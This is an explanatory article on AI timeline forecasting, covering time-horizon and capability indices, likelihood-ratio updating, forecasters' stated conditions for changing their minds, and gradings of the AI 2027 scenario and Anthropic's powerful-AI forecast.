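# Evidence that would point to longer AI timelines, and how to judge it

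## What an AI timeline is and when bad news counts against it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or carrying out AI research without people. Published forecasts differ by decades. When a benchmark stalls, a new model disappoints or a company cancels a data-center lease, commentators often argue that the forecast date should move later. Whether it should depends on what the forecast covers and how often the same event would happen even if progress were fast.

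### What the date in a forecast means

A single year is a poor summary of a timeline, so careful forecasters give a probability for each date. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. This forecast puts 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and spreads the next 40% over more than fifty years. Quoting only "2032" leaves out both the real chance of an early arrival and the long tail of later dates.

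The most likely single year can also differ from the median. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By then, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems) to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

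Because a timeline is a curve, the same evidence can raise some parts of it and lower others. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Its author also saw a reasonable case that the year's progress raised the chance of automation by 2033, since it made a steady trend look more trustworthy, but he judged the downward considerations to be stronger.

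People who name different years may also have different milestones in mind. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more demanding milestone, at which the company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. The group also forecasts a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

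"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no such agreed definition. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, and the answers also changed greatly with the wording of the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used another term, "powerful AI", for what it expects by early 2027. That prediction was too vague to check until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made it more precise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that some people are really forecasting effects on the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects an AC in 2027 and someone who expects AGI in 2047 could therefore agree about every event of the next two years.

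### Two yardsticks: time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard series in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff time human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and run AI agents on the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time, and read off the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure,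 put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of any one model's horizon. METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for timing humans could change the horizon values by a factor of more than 1.25, and noted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish faster than the professionals it timed. Because METR applies its conventions consistently, these errors shift all models' horizons in much the same way and have little effect on the doubling time. This makes a slowdown in the trend easier to establish than the exact horizon of a particular model.

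The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines overlapping results with a statistical fit in which success on harder benchmarks counts for more. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Equal differences in score should represent equal gains in capability, so a change in slope is meaningful even though an absolute score is not. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

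Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the old correspondence still held, that increase would equal about one doubling. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, and a model that is excellent in one specialty may score low.

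### The chain from money to capability

Forecasts of short AI timelines rely on a chain of causes. Money buys computing power, which together with better methods produces more capable models. Those models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power, and they also speed up the research that leads to the next models.

Each link has its own growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he had data for. Computing power has grown more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues estimated that newly added AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. They saw some signs of further slowing, but these were not statistically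 significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

The AI Futures Project modeled how these links interact, starting from the time-horizon trend. Limits on chip production, investment, energy or recruitment would slow the trend, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Once AI can do all the coding, the project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less, because researchers will still have limited computing power for experiments. From then on, the speed of progress would depend more on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments.

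Bad news can bear on any of these links.

| Link | Typical bad news | How it could delay a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cancelled data-center leases, lower capital spending, chip or power shortages | Companies run fewer and smaller experiments and training runs, usually after a lag |
| Capability | A stalled benchmark, a disappointing training run, a long gap between releases, persistent errors | Each unit of computing power yields less ability than the trend implies |
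| Use | Flat revenue, failed company deployments | Less money comes in for the next round of computing power |
| Feedback | Trials in which AI slows developers down, little measured speed-up of research | Research goes on at roughly human speed |

It matters which link in the chain the bad news affects, because forecasts for different dates depend on different links. When a company cancels a lease this year, the lease was usually for computing power in a later year, so the cancellation matters little to a forecast for 2027 and more to one for 2030. Deployments may fail more because of the customer's data and management than because of the model, but the failures still matter if they reduce the revenue that pays for expansion.

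The shortest forecasts depend most, though not entirely, on feedback. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still got an SAR by about the end of 2027. Evidence that the feedback has stopped growing would therefore weaken their case but not remove it. It would be weakened more by evidence that the recent pace was temporary, since the straight line extends that pace.

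### How far a piece of news should move a forecast

The useful measure here is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if progress is slow than if it is fast. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds of slow after the news = odds of slow before × (chance of the news if slow ÷ chance of the news if fast)

Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A leading company then releases a flagship model that scores well below trend. If the chance of such a release is 10% when progress is fast and 30% when it is slow, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of slow progress, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

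Now suppose such flops are common even when progress is fast, because companies botch individual runs, release cheaper models first or do badly on whichever test got the most attention. If the same signal appears 25% of the time when progress is fast, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability of slow progress rises only to about 55%. The two cases differ only in how often the disappointment would occur if progress were fast, and people tend to leave that number out.

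To see what this does to a date, suppose the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Before the news, the reader's overall chance is 45%. The strong signal cuts it to about 28%, the weak one only to about 42%. (These inputs are illustrative. Anyone applying the method has to estimate them, usually from past cases.)

Two people who agree on the strength of the same evidence can still reach different conclusions if they started with different beliefs. A reader who began 90% sure of fast progress would put slow progress at 25% after the strong signal.

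Readers should discount a single good release about as heavily as a single bad one. Bogaart and colleagues, for example, noted that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above what the recent trend predicted, but cautioned that the score was one data point.

### Three reasons a date can move later

A technical limit means that the methods stop producing progress. In his part of the AI Futures Project forecast, Kokotajlo dismissed most claimed limits on current AI but found two plausible: difficulty learning continually while in use, and difficulty learning efficiently from little data. Lifland suspected that a shortage of good training data would lengthen timelines a bit. Evidence of a technical limit should change a forecast the most, because more money may not remove the limit.

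A shortage of money or supply slows progress without showing that the goal is harder to reach. Investors may lose patience, or chip makers and power companies may fail to keep up with demand. The slowdown can be large, but it can reverse once funding returns or new factories open. News of a shortage is therefore mainly a reason to move probability from the next few years to the years just after.

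A deliberate slowdown is a pause or delay that developers or governments choose, and it is not evidence about what is technically possible. Such a slowdown was under debate in late 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if companies pause in 2027 and no SAR appears, the forecast will not have been tested. This condition also makes a wrong forecast easy to excuse, so it matters whether any pause was long enough to explain the delay. For someone who wants to know when the technology will arrive, though, a pause matters as much as any other cause of delay.

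### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues revised dates they had published less than three months earlier. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their largest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there was a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months.

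Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but not their full extent. He thinks the chance of an SAR in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He also thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mother Jones found that even among those most worried about AI takeover, the common view is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

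The case for longer timelines rests on evidence from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are more than thirty times as long. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, so unclear instructions alone do not explain the gap. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's November research found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

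The much later dates, such as 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey, are weak evidence for any particular year. They predate most of the progress now in dispute, and the AI Futures Project doubts that most of the experts behind such surveys had thought about the question in depth. But they show that many people in the field recently expected AGI to take decades, and about a year of fast benchmark gains at one company, with most of the supporting data withheld, is weak grounds for ruling that out.

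## Which forecasters have said in advance what would lengthen their timelines

Writing down in advance what would change a forecast makes it harder to interpret later evidence to fit the forecast one already holds. Several well-known forecasters have named signs that would change their minds, but they rarely specified all three of a number, a date and how much their forecast would change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came closest, and he lengthened his timeline when the very fast progress he had thought possible failed to appear.

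### Forecasters who thought automation could come within years

In early 2025 Greenblatt saw good arguments for very rapid progress, partly because AI companies could do far more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. In an August review of the year for Redwood Research, he wrote that such progress might have meant 8-hour time horizons, at 50% success, by then. A few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, he predicted a horizon of about 2.75 hours for the model and counted anything above 6 hours as a sign of fast progress. METR measured about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

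Greenblatt then cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. These changes imply that he treated the evidence as about 1.9 times more probable if automation would miss the 2029 date than if it would meet it, but only about 1.2 times more probable for the 2033 date. The nearer date moved more because it depended on a faster pace. Horizons would have had to double every 96 days to reach month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028, but in 2025 they had doubled about every 135 days. Even after that point, he expected it to take perhaps two more years before AI could automate research engineering.

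His new forecast could also be checked. It had horizons doubling about every 170 days and reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was well above that, at about twice the historical pace.

Two participants in a 2025 forum discussion of *AI 2027* made simpler commitments. One, who gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI coders by mid-2028, asked the other, a skeptic, whether METR's horizons would plateau within a year or grow at least fourfold. The skeptic expected a plateau, and was most confident that there would be no sixteenfold improvement in two years. The first participant agreed that his timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind METR's trend, though neither said how many years that meant. The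 skeptic said he would become very worried if the trend continued. It has continued, so only the skeptic's condition has been met. A third participant thought the trend could continue without models becoming able to do an engineer's ordinary work, which is close to the argument Naam now makes from company data.

The AI Futures Project has made its commitments mostly by publishing full probability distributions. In December 2025 it pushed back its model's date for full coding automation by about three to five years, largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. No condition announced in advance triggered the change. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported Kokotajlo's view that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

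The same quantity then surprised the team in the opposite direction. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report implied 1.7 times. That is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress was running about 1.9 times as fast as before and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030, before both moved to 2027.

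Because the August forecast was a number, readers can see how large the surprise was. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) also found the speed-up much larger than he had expected, but he described his surprise in words, so it is harder to tell how far his forecast should move. A result that a forecaster gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to check the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, attributing the same 80% of the increase to AI would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.24 times, which is inside the range Greenblatt had expected.

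Steve Newman published the most detailed list of signs in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and described two worlds. In the slow one, AI has not drastically changed the overall order of things by 2035. In the fast one, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028 if several further things went right. He then listed about ten signs of the fast world, including:

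- at least one more major step forward in reasoning models during 2025
- agents that plan coherently over several hours, on tasks without clear right answers
- a larger model that improves on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 did
- capital spending on data centers that keeps growing geometrically
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI learn continuously

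If AGI was close, Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that it was not close.

The results so far are mixed. Mathematical reasoning has gone further than Newman asked for. OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. But Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, judged in September 2026 that the strongest models still needed far more training data than people and struggled to learn reliably from experience. Newman had suspected that AGI within three or four years would require a breakthrough on that problem. Read strictly, his condition that "more or less all" of the signs appear looks unmet. But he did not weight the signs, so it is unclear whether great strength in mathematics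 makes up for weak continual learning.

His treatment of adoption has a similar problem. He would not count slow adoption against the fast world if the cause was regulation or inertia, unless it held back AI development itself. But he also allowed that strong inertia might show that AI was still inflexible. Two people could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same disappointing adoption figures.

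In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between Tsvi and Abram, Abram put about 50% on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. He accepted that language models did poorly on novel tasks, needed much more data than people and failed to combine what they knew, and wrote that these weaknesses would suggest longer timelines if they persisted. He gave no date by which they should disappear. He also admitted that his median swung between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he had talked to recently. That is a good reason to write conditions down, because they stay fixed when the forecaster's estimate moves.

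### Forecasters who expect slower progress

People with long timelines should likewise say in advance what would shorten them. In his September essay, Naam estimated that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate could serve as such a commitment, but it has no date attached, and some of his evidence suggests a more specific test. He noted that Anthropic's data on its own research and development showed no tasks that AI had completed autonomously. A growing share of such tasks in a later edition of the data would count against his view.

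Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's September case in four arguments, one of which was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report put that argument in doubt two months later. Naam replied that Anthropic had sped up, but largely because it was catching up with the frontier, and he gave the most weight to the short tasks that models complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google. He had already used the OpenAI data in September, so he did not invent a new test to escape a bad result. Still, he should be somewhat less confident in his case now that one of its four arguments is in doubt.

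The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave a different reason for caution. He argued that companies had trouble getting humanlike labor out of language models because of a basic limit in the models, which he discussed under the heading of continual learning. By late 2026, Noahpinion was quoting his argument, based on the sudden progress in mathematics, that AI might soon improve itself rapidly. If a forecaster names one obstacle and then changes his mind for another reason, his original condition left out something he cared about.

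In an October 2025 essay on an effective altruism forum, one writer took a much more extreme position, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The writer defined AGI as AI that matches people in reliability, creativity and learning from few examples, and considered economically valuable work the best test. The essay also listed things language models had not done, such as making a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came within a year, appears to be an example of this, though it does not meet the full definition of AGI.

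Even so, it could hardly move the forecast. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees evidence ten times more probable if AGI is near than if it isn't should end up at about 1%. Reaching 10% would take evidence about 111 times more probable. Anyone who gives a probability as low as 0.1% should be able to say what evidence could be that strong.

| Forecaster | Sign given in advance | Number and date | What followed | Effect on the forecast |
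|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Very fast progress in 2025 | Above 6 hours for GPT-5; 8 hours by August 2025 in his later account | About 2.3 hours | Automation by 2029 cut from 25% to 15% |
| Participant in forum discussion of *AI 2027* | Horizons fall behind METR's trend | Proposed test: fourfold growth in a year | Trend continued | Condition for lengthening not met |
| AI Futures Project | Distribution for AI's speed-up of research | Under 4% on 1.7 times or more in November 2026 | METR's figures implied 1.7 times | SAR now expected in 2027 |
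| Newman | About ten signs of a fast world | Dates for 2025 and 2026, few numbers | Strong in mathematics, weak in continual learning | No rule for a mixed result |
| Abram | Lasting weakness on novel tasks, heavy need for data | Neither | Mathematics improved greatly, need for data remains | No date on which to judge |
| Naam | Feedback too weak to sustain itself | 5 to 10 times too weak, no date | METR found faster progress at Anthropic | Still expects no imminent explosion |
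| Patel | Limits on continual learning | Neither | Rapid progress in mathematics | Now argues that AI may soon improve itself rapidly |
| Forum essayist | Valuable real work, original discoveries | Below 0.1% within seven years | OpenAI reported a major proof | Starting odds leave little room to move |

The table has too few rows to show that either camp keeps better records. Most of the forecasters who gave numbers model AI progress for a living. Their errors were also the easiest to see, but that is not a reason to trust them less.

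### Writing a condition that someone can check

To state a usable condition, a forecaster has to say what people could observe by a given date, who will measure it, and how likely the observation is if progress is fast and if it is slow. Readers can then work out the likelihood ratio before the result is known. A date for the milestone alone is not enough. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, for example, doesn't include signs to look for before then.

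One of Newman's signs shows how to improve a vague condition. In the fast world, he wrote, people would use AI for tasks that take progressively longer, and would find the wait and the cost worthwhile. He didn't specify which people, how much longer or by when. OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks now allow a more exact version:

> This condition is met if, by the end of August 2027, OpenAI's published data show that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time less than doubled between October 2026 and June 2027. The probability of that is 20% if progress is fast and 65% if progress is slow. The condition lapses if OpenAI publishes no comparable figures or if developers pause frontier work for more than two months.

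If real tasks lengthened as fast as METR's horizons did in 2025, doubling every 135 days, they would grow about 3.5 times in those eight months. Growth below the threshold of two times would therefore be a clear shortfall, though noise could still cause it. The comparison has to use one method for both months, because OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. The two percentages are illustrative, and a skeptic and an optimist should argue about them before the data come out.

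With these figures, the likelihood ratio is 3.25. A reader who thinks fast and slow progress equally likely would put slow progress at about 76% if the shortfall appears and about 30% if it doesn't. Anyone who says in advance that a result would lengthen their timelines must therefore shorten them if that result doesn't appear.

One company's tasks can't settle the question, because researchers may give AI harder kinds of work as it improves, which would hide real progress, and another company may be further ahead. Both problems are reasons to choose probabilities that are closer together, which makes the ratio smaller.

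### Reasons for not committing

The AI Futures Project distrusted a single threshold because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Forecasters also disagreed strongly, they wrote, about whether the trend would bend upward. They preferred to use coding uplift. They estimated how long the part of the uplift above 1 takes to double, so that an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after two, and extended that growth until it reached the level of an Automated Coder. This is a good reason not to name the horizon at which coding is automated, but forecasters can still say how fast they expect a measure to grow, and the project's own August forecast put probabilities on such growth.

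A condition that covers several companies over a year is also less affected by noise in single releases than one that depends on a particular model. A commenter on Greenblatt's review suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case its modest gains would reveal little about the limits of the technology. Redwood Research (2025) replied that most of the change in forecast came from the year as a whole, and that the release was only the occasion for writing it up.

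Abram had deeper doubts. He pointed out that language-model developers had already changed methods twice, first by training models to chat and then by training them to reason at length. Developers can also keep trying after a failure, and models may not need to improve at everything to speed up AI research. No single weakness would then be decisive evidence for longer timelines. But a forecaster who relies on new methods can still say how often to expect them.

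Newman's fast world requires at least one major breakthrough a year, while his slow world gets one every few years. If breakthroughs come at random, the chance of seeing none in two years is about 14% if they average one a year and about 51% if they average one every three years. Two years without a breakthrough would therefore be strong evidence for the slow world, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. But it would be hard to agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough and who decides.

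The hardest objection is that the most important evidence is private. Newman thought the key question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and doubted outsiders would be able to see the answer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic but could not publish the key evidence, and that outside evaluators still get access only at the companies' discretion. A condition that depends on such evidence may never resolve, so it needs a public substitute.

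Weaker public substitutes exist. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi criticized forecasters who changed their minds only after METR's report, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks before that report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic has an interest in appearing to be ahead, so its figure should get a lower likelihood ratio than an outside audit. Forecasters who had included that discount in their conditions could have partly updated their timelines in September.

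## Whether a short forecast can be shown wrong before its date

A forecast that gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 is not shown wrong if 2028 begins without it, since half of all such forecasts should miss. Early warnings may also be hard to find. If AI sharply speeds up its own development only in the last few months, the world nine months before the milestone could look much like the world nine years before it. Newman argued on his blog, Second Thoughts, that people who expect an explosion and people who expect complications make much the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean there is nothing to learn from before then, and Newman softened the sentence. Lifland expects useful evidence to come earlier, but he worries that people will not update on it because none of it will be conclusive.

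Some evidence comes before the forecast date. Time passes without the milestone, and the steps that should lead up to it either happen on schedule or don't.

### What waiting alone does to a forecast

A forecaster might give an event a 25% chance of happening by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2029. If it hasn't happened by mid-2027, the first 25% is ruled out and the remaining 75% is scaled up to 100%. The chance that it happens by the end of 2027 is now 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. The new median is the 62.5% point on the original curve, where half of the remaining 75% is used up. If the probability is spread evenly between the stated dates, that point falls at the end of 2028.

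At the start of 2027, the median was the end of that year, 12 months away. Six months without the milestone have moved it to the end of 2028, 18 months away. If the rest of 2027 passes without the milestone too, the median will move to the end of 2029, 24 months away. A forecaster who still says "end of 2027" in July has therefore become more confident, and should be able to name the evidence that offset the six months without the milestone.

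How far the median moves depends on a part of the probability curve that forecasters seldom quote. If the forecaster had instead given 95% by mid-2028, perhaps because some trend needed only a few more doublings, the same six months would move the median only to late February 2028.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast is the first of the prominent short ones to come due. In March 2025 the company published recommendations for the White House's AI action plan. Its blog post said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while the submission said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cited, said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Redwood Research pointed out these differences. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about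 50%, and put his own at about 6%.

Amodei's description is demanding, covering systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work for days or weeks on their own, and run as millions of copies. Greenblatt inferred that such systems could do nearly all AI research without people, nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would call the forecast clearly falsified if AIs obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. This test is lenient, because the forecast would not be clearly falsified if AIs could do any one of the three.

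Even a clear failure would be limited evidence by itself. Someone who gave the event a 50% chance also gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't happen, while someone who gave it 6% gave a 94% chance that it wouldn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.9. A reader who had trusted the two views equally would move to about 65% for Greenblatt's, the 6% forecast.

Greenblatt therefore looked for earlier tests. Anthropic had published almost none, apart from Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Greenblatt thought this had not come true and was also a poor measure, since Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI probably wrote most of their committed code. So he built his own schedule from the path in *AI 2027*. He judged that reality was about four months behind that path in October 2025, and compressed the remaining steps into about 60%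 of the time so that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027.

| Date | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's view required | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Anthropic's staff reported a median speed-up of 2 in coding |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Reported coding speed-up reached 4 by August; task length far short at OpenAI |
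| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months | Nothing public shows such task lengths on ordinary company work |
| October–November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked software projects from scratch | Greenblatt himself found that AI often could |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Speed-up well below the level associated with full automation |
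| February–March 2027 | AI fully automates AI research, then powerful AI arrives | Not yet due |

The survey figures come closest to the schedule. Lifland and colleagues reported in August that surveys of Anthropic's staff had put coding uplift at 1.25 times, rising to 4 times within seven months. The surveys covered coding, whereas Greenblatt's figures covered all of a research engineer's work, including design and meetings. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues equated an uplift of about 20 times with an Automated Coder, so December's milestone looks out of reach.

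Task length is much further behind, at least where anyone has published data. Anthropic forecast that by June, AI would succeed on the vast majority of tasks that take an engineer a day or two. Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI is about 16 minutes. He also pointed out that Anthropic has not released comparable data, which would be the best test of its forecast.

Greenblatt's largest error was on easily checked work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put time horizons on such software tasks at around 20 times those on METR's tasks, where he had expected about 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he did not see that gap growing quickly. Naam thinks the gap is much larger and widening. Whichever of them is right, easily checked projects are the milestone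 most likely to be met early and the least informative about ordinary research.

One comparison points the other way. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's November findings imply that AI is speeding up progress by about that much. If both estimates were right, Anthropic's engineers would already be about ten times faster, well past September's milestone of five times, yet surveys a few months earlier showed a fourfold speed-up for coding alone. Either Greenblatt's conversion was too pessimistic, AI is helping with more than engineering, or METR's estimate is too high.

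Greenblatt had also said how people should update in each case. If 2026 went faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would shorten his timeline, and he thought Anthropic should lengthen its own. The year seems to have gone roughly that way.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave dates and numbers for intermediate steps, so readers could start checking it within months. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

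A pace score compares how far a quantity has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then. The scenario predicted that coding models would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so models made about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also predicted that a leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, reached $500 billion around October, taking roughly twice as long as predicted.

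Averaging these scores by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They did not want it to dominate the result because they were more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power would achieve.

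The choice affects the dates that the score implies. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, filled 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, while dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and after allowing for that, they found that the 65% score implied mid-2028 to mid-2030.

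Valuations were graded at 44% of the scenario's pace, but Lifland later wrote in the comments on Second Thoughts that they had come back to about the predicted level and that revenue was further ahead of its predicted level than before. A new grading at that point would have given a higher score.

The lowest score, 17%, was also the easiest to misread. It was for AI software R&D uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up progress in AI software, which Newman called the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo explained that the starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Uplift had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower level. For example, if forecasters thought uplift was 1.3 and would reach 1.5 in a year, but it actually rose from 1.15 to 1.34, then it grew almost exactly as predicted. Measured from the mistaken 1.3, though, it covered only a fifth of the predicted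 increase. A lower starting level lengthens a timeline, but by much less than growth at a fifth of the expected speed would.

Time horizons had the opposite problem, since they gave two scores. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the April 2025 model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A critic can fairly judge the forecast by the published curve, but someone estimating the future date should care more about the corrected one.

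Events can also fall behind a scenario's schedule without contradicting the underlying forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, described it on Astral Codex Ten as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so events should move more slowly about four times in five. A takeoff starting in late 2027 or mid-2028 is close to the 2028 median Kokotajlo held at publication. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* adds that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that changing them later would have taken a lot of work.

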